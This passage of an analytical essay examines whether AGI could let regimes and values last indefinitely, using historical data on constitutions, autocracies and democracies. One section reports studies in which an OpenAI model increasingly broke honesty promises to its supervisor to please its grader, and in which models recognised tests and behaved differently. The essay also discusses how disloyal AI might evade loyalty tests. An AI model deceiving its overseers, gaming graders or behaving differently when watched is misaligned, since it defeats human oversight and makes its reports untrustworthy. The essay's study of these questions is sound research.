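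Nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the problem is easier for a dominant institution than for today's companies. An AI company has to keep up with its competitors, while a dominant institution could ban competing systems and spend decades studying how one of its own works. The institution also wouldn't need to get the goal exactly right. An AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction can misjudge some unusual cases if it stops all the flagrant ones. And a group that worries about its descendants' values might rather hand power to an AI once, even imperfectly, than hand it imperfectly to each new generation, since the AI would never have to pass it on.

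Copies of people would make less reliable staff than AI systems designed to care about the institution. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy might want its own comfort and power. A government of Stalins, each as ambitious and suspicious as the original, would probably not be very stable.

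This part of the argument fails if alignment is impossible or nobody solves it in time. In that case, the authors think it more likely that misaligned AI systems would end up ruling the world than that ordinary human politics would continue. They leave open whether those systems' values would be stable.

### Checks against drift

Error correction protects data, but it wouldn't stop an AI from changing its mind after learning something new, because that isn't a computing error. An AI whose goal is stored separately from everything else it knows might learn indefinitely without the goal changing. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if the same is true of AGI, any new experience might shift its values slightly.

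The institution could respond by giving less power to systems that have learned a lot and more to systems that have barely changed. It could reset most workers to a tested state after each task. A research system that has to think about one subject for years can't be reset that often, but a copy that has spent much less time on the subject could inspect each new design before anyone builds it.

For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original judge. Each would get a different summary of the case, with the arguments in a different order, and the copies would then discuss the case and vote. If the order of the arguments changed the verdict, the institution would know that something besides the original values was affecting it. Voting removes random drift, but not a change that every copy undergoes.

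It isn't always clear what counts as drift. Suppose the goal is to preserve democracy, and someone makes a million digital copies of one citizen, all of whom ask to vote. The original judge never considered this. If a better-informed copy of the judge lets them vote, it may have applied the old values correctly to a new case, or it may have acquired new ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving a less-informed copy of the judge an accurate summary of the better-informed copy's reasoning. If the less-informed copy is confident that the other has broken a rule the less-informed copy never wanted broken, the institution can treat the change as drift.

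This test would also flag a lot of moral progress. A slaveholder in 1787 who read an accurate account of his later conversion to abolitionism might well have said that his future self had been corrupted. The three authors acknowledge that their methods would suppress both unwanted changes and changes that come from reflection, and they hope many institutions would choose to allow the latter.

An institution that cared only about stability could go further. If an argument reliably changed its judges' minds, the institution could train weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep everyone else away from it. It could stop all philosophy, and even incoherent values might then last, because nobody would be able to notice the incoherence. If careful reflection eventually leads everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refuse to reflect could keep very different values. The institution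 could also stop technological progress so that fewer new cases came up, but a society that did this too early might never be able to leave the Earth.

All of this relies on tests of loyalty. The institution could put a system in thousands of simulated emergencies, and testers as capable as the system would know about any clue that could reveal the simulation. However, they couldn't fake every situation. A disloyal system might behave perfectly until someone showed it the factors of an enormous number, which it could easily check but the testers couldn't calculate. The institution would then have to supervise it whenever something unprecedented came up, or read its intentions from its internal workings. Resetting and interrogating minds in this way might also be a serious wrong if the minds could suffer, though that wouldn't deter an unscrupulous institution.

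### Rivals and disasters

A dominant institution would also have to stop anyone else from overthrowing it. The most extreme way to do this without killing people would be to assign one loyal AI to watch each person. *AGI and Lock-in* estimated that, when it was published, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock for a year would cost about $700 trillion, or seven times the world's annual output, even if enough chips existed. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to about 7 per cent of output, and would take less than a decade at the fastest of those rates and about 26 years at the slowest. An economy with AGI might also be far larger, which would make the cost a smaller share of output.

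Much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. If its AI soldiers were loyal whatever the public thought, it would also have less reason than human dictators to censor people, unless some ideas could corrupt the soldiers.

Natural disasters would threaten an AI civilisation less than they threaten people. Ord estimates that humanity has about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of extinction or permanent collapse from natural causes. At that rate, a civilisation would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. But large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people everywhere mainly because dust blocks the sun and crops fail. Machines with nuclear power could wait until the dust cleared, and pandemics wouldn't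 affect them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storing information and holding off rivals are solid, but they are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have thought of every way values might change. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology.

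### Immortal rulers and designed successors

MacAskill describes several other ways values might last, most of which don't need an institution built for the purpose. The simplest is that powerful people might stop dying, either because medicine ends ageing or because they upload their minds. Whoever held power when AGI arrived could then still hold it thousands of years later.

Immortality alone might not prolong a dictator's rule by much. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Most dictators must therefore lose power for reasons other than aging. Immortality would matter far more to a dictator who had already made rebellion and invasion impossible, since death would then be the main remaining threat.

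Values could also outlast the people who hold them if each generation could choose the values of the next. Parents and schools already try to do this, with mixed results, but the designers of an AI system might be able to choose its preferences precisely, and MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems. A dictator who designed people to support the regime wouldn't need to spy on them, because they would never rebel. Values might become fixed even in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents could end it by designing children who agree with them.

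People might also fix their own values. A religious zealot could alter their own mind so that no evidence would weaken their faith, and a party member might prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. Someone who chose to want to obey a certain teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would have no reason to undo the choice. MacAskill thinks social pressure could make such changes common, because people might demand that their neighbours become unable to hold views they find abhorrent.

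A new invention might disturb these arrangements by helping a movement spread, as the printing press helped Protestantism. Such disruptions would end at technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has made all the major inventions it ever will.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. During that time, they find ways to secure the next twenty, and during those twenty, the next forty. If this continues, they have reached what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", and a short period of secure power becomes permanent. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone knows how to make a regime last for a million years.

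The chance that this works depends on how fast the risk falls. Let p₁ be the chance that the leaders lose power in the first stage, p₂ the chance that they lose it in the second if they have survived the first, and so on. The probability that they keep power forever is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at every stage, the product is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, the leaders have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving fifty, and zero probability of keeping power forever.

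The leaders have some chance of keeping power permanently exactly when the risks at each stage, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, add up to a finite number and no single stage is certain to end their rule. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, the sum is 20 per cent. If the risk is instead 10 per cent divided by the number of the stage (10, 5, 3.3 and so on), it still shrinks toward zero, but the sum is infinite and the leaders are certain to lose power eventually.

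But "in the end" can be a very long time away. Because each stage is twice as long as the one before, the first 17 together last more than a million years, and the first 37 last more than a trillion.

| Risk at each stage | Survives a million years | Survives a trillion years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 17% | 2% | 0 |
| 10% divided by the stage number | 70% | 65% | 0 |
| 10%, halving each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |

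In practice, the first few dozen risks matter more than the infinite sum. Even in the top row, the leaders are getting better at staying in power, because a 10 per cent risk spread over 20 years is about half the annual risk of one spread over 10. A regime that faced the same risk every year would do far worse. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of about one in ten million.

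This arithmetic also qualifies the claim that a civilisation with a fixed yearly chance of falling into a permanent state will eventually fall into one. A state with a fixed yearly chance of ending will eventually end, so it is permanent only if its occupants keep reducing that chance. MacAskill assumes in his story that they can, and that each period of power is long enough to secure the next. This is plausible while there are obvious improvements to make, such as replacing human guards with loyal machines. It is less plausible for risks the leaders don't know about, which may not fall at all. Someone who thought the risk was equally likely to keep halving or to stay at 10 per cent should put the chance of permanent power at about 41 per cent.

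MacAskill suggests that the American Founding Fathers may already have achieved something similar. Some of their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years, and they could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds them into institutions that AGI enforces. But the founders couldn't have planned this, and it would depend heavily on luck. Their influence would have persisted, but this would hardly be a case of leaders securing one period of power after another.

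### Why firms and software change

Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations outlive their members but change their aims, which is an objection to all of these methods. The review on Overcoming Bias adds the example of computer software, which doesn't age either. Programmers keep changing what it does, and neglected software "rots" until it no longer works properly.

A firm is immortal only in a loose sense, though. One reader of Hanson's review replied that firms do age, because founders leave and the secrets of their success get lost or diluted. An institution that kept its founder's mind and reset its staff wouldn't age in this way. Competitors also force firms to change, but a dominant institution wouldn't have any.

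Software is the better comparison, because people can already copy it perfectly. An old program can stop working even though its instructions are intact, because the machines and other programs around it have changed. An institution could preserve its own machines, but its values would still have to apply to a changing world. In a society of copied and merged minds, a perfectly preserved rule about "persons" might be as useless as a program for a computer that no longer exists. The institution could ask its original judge how to apply the rule, though the judge might find the question meaningless, or it could stop the world from changing so much. The objection therefore seems strongest against an institution that wants both fixed values and rapid progress.

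Hanson also doubts that AGIs will keep their values in a separate module that learning doesn't change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't assume they will, which is why they want resets and supervisors. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether supervisors could detect value drift before it spread to them, which no institution has yet shown to be possible.

### Whether AI systems keep their values in training

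Present AI systems provide some evidence, although no developer has tried to build one that keeps its values for centuries. Researchers can observe what happens to a model's behaviour as its training continues. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

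In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model cares more about its grader or about its developer's leaders. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the second described the reverse. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to finish. A model that cared more about the grader would break its promise more often after training on the first set, and one that cared more about OpenAI's leaders would break it more often after training on the second.

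The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version did so 87 and 9 per cent of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less.

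A dominant institution would worry about this kind of drift, which nobody asked for and which came from successful training. It is also a problem for loyalty tests, because a system that wanted to please its testers would pass them. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognised the experiment as a test and sided with users or developers for that reason. If nine AI judges had all learned to please whoever graded them, they could vote unanimously for the wrong answer, and adding more copies wouldn't help because they would share the same cause of failure.

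The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's for this to count strongly against the original result. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that the variety of training tasks could matter. Thinking about the grader helps in every task, while most other habits help in only a few, so more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to outcompete them, even if it is very rare at the start. If that is right, an AI trained to do every job in a government would be harder to keep loyal than one trained to do a single job.

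Goals can also change in other ways. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. A system trained to guard a constitution might therefore learn to pursue something more conspicuous that was present during training instead.

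Training can also improve a model's values and make them harder to dislodge. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better than one trained with the same computing power on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9 percentage points across all the tests. The researchers then trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, to see whether this would corrupt their behaviour elsewhere. The model trained on the beneficial traits deteriorated less. This persistence is useful, but it is far short of what an institution would need to last a million years.

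A developer who understood exactly how training shapes goals could do better, and researchers are working toward that understanding. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers prevent misaligned traits by addressing their causes, but the same knowledge would help an institution that wanted to keep bad values.

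All these experiments changed a model by training it further. An institution could instead stop training its systems and run exact copies of the old ones, which wouldn't drift in this way. But those copies could learn only what fits in temporary memory, and they would lose it at each reset. The evidence so far suggests that letting AI systems keep learning puts their values at risk, but there is little evidence about how far a careful institution could reduce that risk.

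### Aliens, exhausted resources and unknown physics

Even a perfectly loyal institution would eventually have to spread into space to survive, because the ageing sun will kill all complex life on Earth in one or two billion years. If the institution had stopped technological progress to protect its values, it would have to restart that progress, unless it had developed the necessary spacecraft before stopping. Colonies in distant galaxies couldn't consult each other, but each could take a copy of the original values and fixed procedures for settling disagreements if they ever met again.

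Hanson expects any power that dominates the Earth's civilisation to face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider aliens the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise permanent order. The aliens might be stronger, and an institution that had suppressed every rival at home would have had no practice in dealing with them. But if occupied territory turned out to be almost impossible to take, the institution could keep what it had. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach, so an institution that controlled all the remaining ones would never meet an outsider again.

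Eventually the usable energy will run out, as the second law of thermodynamics predicts. Unknown physics might bring the end sooner. A trillion years is more than 70 times the present age of the universe, which scientists have studied for only a few hundred years. Standard cosmology doesn't predict a disaster such as a "Big Rip", in which the expansion of space would tear everything apart, but it might be wrong.

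Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give at least a 20 per cent probability that a society stable for a trillion years is feasible, and they think the arguments support this minimum fairly robustly. Leaving aliens aside, they think such a society is more likely than not to be feasible.

### From feasible to likely

These are probabilities that somebody could build such a society, and they are much weaker evidence about whether anybody will. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that almost nobody may want to create an institution that they couldn't alter if they later changed their minds. They also expect getting powerful groups to agree to be a bigger obstacle than the cost, though AI that enforces treaties might help.

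There are reasons to expect people to try to keep their values fixed. MacAskill points out that rulers have often gone to extremes to suppress rival beliefs. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Better-intentioned people might want permanent bans on weapons that could end civilisation. And if AGI made wars and revolutions happen many times faster, leaders might build very stable institutions just to survive for a normal lifetime. Making those institutions last much longer might then take little extra effort.

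Values might also become harder to change without a dominant power, and without anyone wanting this. Tomašev and colleagues model people whose AI assistants act on a picture of their users' past values, which pulls the users back toward those values. Suppose social conditions change steadily and users learn from them at a rate w. The assistant pulls with strength α and updates its picture of the user at a rate λ. If we leave out random changes and differences between neighbours, the equations imply that a user's values lag behind conditions by (1 + α/λ)/w steps. If w is 0.1, the lag without an assistant is 10 steps. An assistant with α at 0.1 and λ at 0.05 triples it to 30. With the same w and α, if the assistant never updates its picture, the user's values change only half as fast as conditions do and keep falling further behind. This is a very simple model, and in it values change more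 slowly but don't quite stop changing.

A dominant ruler might want permanent power without wanting permanent values. Such a ruler could use all the methods described in *AGI and Lock-in* to enforce the single rule that everyone must do whatever the ruler currently wants. The AI staff would be perfectly loyal, but policy could still change whenever the ruler's wishes did. This would lock in particular values only if the ruler's opinions settled over thousands of years, and we don't know whether they would because no one has lived that long.

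## How long past regimes and constitutions have lasted

History shows how long political arrangements have lasted and what ended them. But no ruler has yet had perfectly loyal machines, a stored copy of a founder's mind or a cure for ageing, so history can't show directly whether these would make a regime permanent.

How long a political order has lasted depends on whether one counts the ruler, the regime or its values. After Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from his inner circle, took over and kept the same regime going. The clerics who replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979 changed both who governed and what the government was for, though Iran remained an autocracy.

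### Written constitutions

Constitutions have fairly clear start and end dates, which makes them easier to study than most institutions. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, recorded the constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006, except the United Kingdom's. They counted 792, of which 192 were still in force. They treat a constitution as ended when a government suspends it, or replaces it without following the constitution's amendment procedure.

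The average lifespan of a national constitution was 17 years. About 7 per cent of constitutions last less than two years, half have ended by age 18, and only 19 per cent reach 50. These estimates treat constitutions still in force as having lasted at least until 2006. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same researchers, puts the halfway point at 19 years. Constitutions last longest in Western Europe, at 32 years on average, compared with 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. The overall average was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 since.

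Elkins and colleagues think most constitutions end because a leader wants more power than the text allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have stopped President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In the 1990s and 2000s, by contrast, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who wanted another term got their constitutions amended, and the constitutions survived. Consistent with this explanation, a constitution that is much easier to amend than average has an estimated 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is much harder to amend. A constitution can therefore last because it is amended, so its age is little evidence of how much of the original agreement remains.

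### Autocracies

The fullest count of autocracies is in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), which identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which group the leaders come from and who can influence them. A regime therefore continues if one general overthrows another from the same inner circle, but a new one begins if the new general represents a different ethnic group and brings that group to power.

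The typical regime lasted 14 years, but other ways of measuring the survival of autocracy give very different figures.

| What has to survive | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| One autocrat's hold on power | 7 years (average) |
| One autocratic regime | 14 years (median) |
| Unbroken autocracy, under any number of regimes | 23 or 28 years (median, in two datasets) |

Dictatorships survive the fall of the dictator about half the time. When a regime collapses, another autocracy follows more often than a democracy. Fewer than a quarter of all leadership changes in autocracies led to democracy.

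How long a regime lasts depends heavily on its type. Geddes and colleagues distinguish rule by the military as an institution, rule by a dominant party, monarchy, and "personalist" rule, in which one person controls policy and appointments. Military and personalist regimes lasted a median of eight years. Military regimes often negotiated their way out of power, but force ended more than 80 per cent of personalist regimes and more than 60 per cent of dominant-party ones.

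After losing power, 69 per cent of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of dominant-party regimes. A dictator with no plans for the distant future might therefore still want permanent power, because leaving office is dangerous.

### Whether regimes become safer with age

A hazard rate is the chance that something ends in a given year if it has survived until then. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, military regimes fail at about 13 per cent a year and monarchies at about 2 per cent. If those rates stayed constant, half of all military regimes would end within five years and half of all monarchies within 34. If the rate fell with age, an old regime would, on average, have more years left than a new one.

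A constitution's risk of ending in a given year seems to fall only slightly as it ages. If half of constitutions survive to age 18 and 19 per cent reach age 50, the risk averages about 3.8 per cent a year up to age 18 and 3.0 per cent a year from then until 50. It peaks at around ages 10 and 35, and Elkins and colleagues found little sign of constitutions becoming secure until they were almost 50. Even much older constitutions can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

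A falling average risk can also mislead, because fragile regimes tend to end first. Suppose 100 military regimes and 100 monarchies start in the same year, and their annual risks of ending stay at 13 and 2 per cent respectively. The average risk in the first year is 7.5 per cent. After 20 years, about 6 military regimes and 67 monarchies remain, and the average risk is about 3 per cent. An observer who couldn't tell the two types apart would wrongly conclude that these regimes became safer as they aged.

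Lock-in escape velocity, in which leaders keep finding ways to reduce the risk of losing power, requires that risk to fall for one particular regime. Falling averages across many regimes don't show that this happens. The risk would also have to fall a very long way, since even the monarchies' 2 per cent a year is 200,000 times the yearly risk that would give a regime a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

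### Rich democracies and the recent decline

Democracies have done better, at least in rich countries. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi classified 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships in each year from 1950 to 1990. No democracy fell in a country with an income per person above $6,055 (in 1985 dollars), which was Argentina's level in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that line. Of the 69 democracies below it, 39 fell.

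This result doesn't show that rich democracies last forever. If each had a 0.4 per cent chance of falling every year, the chance of seeing no failures in 736 years would still be about one in twenty, yet half of them would fall within about 170 years. The 736 years also aren't independent trials, because many of them come from American allies during the Cold War, which were all under United States protection.

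Later researchers have disputed how income affects democracy. Carles Boix and Susan Stokes (2003) used data going back to the nineteenth century and argued that higher income also makes dictatorships more likely to become democracies, which Przeworski and Limongi had denied. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) compared countries with their own past and found that growing richer didn't make them more democratic. They suggested that much older historical differences had made some countries both rich and democratic. If so, economic growth may not make a poor democracy more likely to last.

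Geddes and colleagues criticise a related claim, that economic crises don't destabilise dictatorships. Przeworski and his co-authors based this claim on data that counted a dictatorship as ended only when a democracy replaced it. The data therefore recorded no change when a crisis brought down one dictator's regime and another dictator took over.

Rich democracies also look less safe than they did in 1997. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy in the late 2010s, when Hungary was far richer than Argentina was in 1975. V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 country experts and covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. Its main index scores each country every year from 0 to 1 on the quality of its elections, its civil liberties and the checks on its government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026)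 finds that 44 countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic, and that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The US score for the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, though the scores for elections were stable.

The size of the global decline in democracy depends on how countries are weighted. If all countries count equally, democracy is back to its 1995 level, about 10 per cent below its peak, but if they are weighted by population, it is back to its 1978 level, 30 per cent below its peak. Nord and colleagues also report that 74 per cent of people live in autocracies, though the figure would be about 56 per cent if V-Dem classified India, which has almost 18 per cent of the world's population, as a democracy. Our World in Data (2022, updated April 2026) concludes that all the leading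 measures of democracy show a decline, and that the decline is substantial but uncertain and limited.

### Succession

In extracts from his work published on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century were fairly short because of something inherent in totalitarianism or by lucky accident. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both communist countries.

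A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that successors are milder because a ruthless dictator gets rid of everyone who is nearly as ruthless, leaving only gentler candidates. North Korea may be an exception because its rulers could raise their own heirs. But this explanation can't be complete, since Stalin succeeded Lenin and was more brutal.

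A totalitarian regime could try to solve the succession problem by shielding future leaders from foreign ideas. Caplan thinks that while freer countries exist, a state that cuts off its elite from the outside world would fall behind its rivals. Soviet party members who saw that other societies were richer and happier lost faith in their own. Caplan therefore sees two main dangers, which are technology that solves the succession problem and movement toward a world government. A world government would leave no other societies to compare it with.

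The neuroscientist and futurist Anders Sandberg is much less worried about immortal dictators. In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), he describes applying a statistical model to data on political leaders to separate the effect of age from other reasons for losing power. In the model, rulers who don't age stay in power four years longer than the average of about twelve. New dictators face a high risk of losing power because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they eliminate competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of ageing. Relatively few dictators die of natural causes while in power, and most are removed by the powerful people around them.

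Caplan gave an 80 per cent chance that a Stalin who didn't age would still have been ruling Russia in 2018. Stalin died in 1953, so this implies a risk of losing power of only about 0.3 per cent a year over 65 years. Monarchs are among the most secure autocrats, and they lose power at about 5 per cent a year even excluding natural deaths. At that rate, the chance of lasting another 65 years is under 4 per cent. Stalin had killed most potential rivals and was surely safer than an average king, but Caplan's estimate requires him to have been about fifteen times safer, which is a lot to assume.

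However, a few very long reigns could account for Sandberg's average. If 95 per cent of dictators gained nothing from immortality and 5 per cent gained 80 years, the average gain would still be four years. Those few would matter most for lock-in. Death may also limit reigns more now than in the past, since Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950.

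Caplan and Sandberg also address partly different questions. Sandberg estimated how long rulers keep power, while Caplan's argument is about what happens to a regime's ideology when they lose it. Communist parties stayed in power after both Stalin and Mao, so a count of regimes would record no change in either case. *When Dictators Die*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, reports that most changes of leadership give a regime's opponents an opening, but that a dictator's death in office does not. This seems to contradict Caplan, but a successor can keep the party in power and still abandon much of what the old leader believed in. The few years Sandberg found may therefore understate how much a ruler's death changes a regime's values.

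### Values that outlast governments

A regime's values can also outlast it. Emperor Justinian's officials compiled Roman law in the 530s. His empire fell in 1453, but scholars in Bologna had begun teaching the compilation centuries earlier, and it still influences the law of most of Europe and Latin America. Ancient Egypt had about thirty dynasties over nearly three thousand years, some separated by long periods of disorder, but new rulers kept restoring the same sacred kingship. Christianity and Islam have outlived every government that existed when they began.

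Writing helped values last. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that the people who wrote the Bible influence the present world more than people who lived before writing. But a text can last while its readers change their minds about what it requires. Christians once used the Bible to defend slavery, and almost none do now.

The US Constitution has been in force since 1789, but much of its content has changed. It originally protected the slave trade until 1808 and required free states to return people who escaped from slavery. Americans have since abolished slavery and given women the vote by amendment, and judges have reinterpreted much of the rest. Elections at fixed intervals, a separate legislature and president, and a federal system have survived. So the Constitution is good evidence that a procedure can last more than two centuries, but weaker evidence that a society's moral views can. V-Dem's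 recent scores also show that checks on a president can weaken in a single year without any change to the text.

Elsewhere, countries have changed their constitutions but kept much of the content. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Some of this similarity may come from features that nearly all constitutions share, rather than from the old document. Chile is a clearer case, because General Pinochet's 1980 constitution remained in force under democracy after his dictatorship ended, though with large amendments.

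### The problem with famous examples

These examples are unrepresentative because people remember the traditions that survived. Manichaeism, a religion founded in Persia in the third century, spread from the Roman Empire to China and lasted for more than a thousand years, but it has almost no followers today. Nobody knows how many smaller religions disappeared without leaving a record.

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from survivors while ignoring the cases that failed. Suppose a thousand religions begin at the same time, and each has a 1 per cent chance of dying out every year. After 500 years, six or seven will probably remain. Someone who studied only those might credit their survival to wise founders or strict rules, even though all the religions faced the same risk.

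The bias appears in figures on constitutions too. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found that Western Europe, the United States and Canada have produced 95 constitutions, which lasted 43 years on average. Those now in force are 105 years old on average. If the 43-year figure counts each current constitution at its present age, and each of the 25 countries has one, then the 70 that ended lasted about 21 years on average. Someone who looked only at current constitutions would think that constitutions usually last for a century.

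Long survival is still some evidence of durability. Religions probably differ in their risk of dying out, so those that last for centuries are likely to be sturdier on average. But they may have been sturdy because they could adapt, in which case their survival would not show that an institution can last while keeping its values unchanged.

### Which causes of instability AI would remove

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have destabilised states: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology and internal rebellion. If AI removed all four, historical failure rates would be a poor guide to the future, but it wouldn't remove them all in the same way or at the same time.

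Foreign pressure can change a country without an invasion. Japan had almost completely given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and it then rearmed, presumably because it feared the well-armed foreigners. AI wouldn't end this pressure just by making every country more capable, and might make it worse if some countries gained much more than others. The pressure would end if one power controlled the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no country had to care what its neighbours did. Even strong defences might not stop citizens from envying life abroad.

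AI could stop rulers' deaths from destabilizing regimes, but going by Sandberg's figures, this would do little to prolong most dictatorships. Loyal AI staff would probably help more because they could prevent coups, though a regime would also need enough power to defeat a rebellion by the rest of the population.

Of the causes of regime collapse, new technology is probably the one AI would make worse first. An AI that speeds up research would give societies more inventions to absorb each year, and some of these would favour new groups or new ideas. Inventions would stop threatening regimes at technological maturity. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this could happen earlier if one coalition were already so dominant that no invention could give a weak faction the upper hand. A regime that wasn't yet dominant would first have to survive the most disruptive period.

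The list leaves out regimes that end because their leaders agree to give up power or accept that they have lost an election. Nearly three-quarters of autocratic collapses without coercion led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those with coercion. AI might make it easier for rulers to stay in power, but it wouldn't make them want to. It could also make stepping down safer, if it enforced a treaty guaranteeing that the next government wouldn't punish them.

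Past instability doesn't show that permanent regimes are impossible. The essay for Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that long periods of change can end, but a roulette wheel slows down because of friction, and people disagree about whether AI would have a similar effect on politics.

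More data of the same kind could not settle the matter either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a type of regime had a yearly risk of failure below one in ten million, a historian would need about 30 million country-years of such regimes without a failure. The dataset of Geddes and colleagues covers 4,587 country-years, during which many regimes failed. No regime in any of these datasets ruled the whole world or had AGI.

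The historical record is a much better guide to a regime's early years, before it has the technologies that might make it permanent. In MacAskill's story of lock-in escape velocity, the leaders begin by securing their power for ten years. Half of all military and personalist regimes since 1946 lasted less than ten years.

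## Whether benevolent rule can sustain itself

Failure rates like these mix good regimes with bad ones. The long-run outcome depends on how often good rule gives way to bad, compared with how often bad gives way to good. Suppose a well-governed country has a 4 per cent chance each year of falling under bad rule, and a badly governed one has a 2 per cent chance of recovering. Over many centuries, such a country would be well governed about a third of the time. If bad rulers could make their power permanent and good ones couldn't, that share would eventually fall to zero.

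Good rule may be more fragile than bad rule, because a ruler who won't jail opponents or rig elections has fewer ways to stay in office. But such a ruler also makes fewer enemies and has less to fear from leaving. Good rulers might want permanent power too. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill notes that it can seem morally reckless not to lock in one's values if fascists might otherwise take over later.

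A ruler who entrenches power for good reasons still has to pass it on. Five emperors governed Rome fairly well from 96 to 180. The first four had no surviving sons and adopted capable adults as their heirs. The fifth, Marcus Aurelius, had a son, Commodus, who inherited the same powers and ruled badly until he was murdered in 192. Civil war followed.

### Who seizes power

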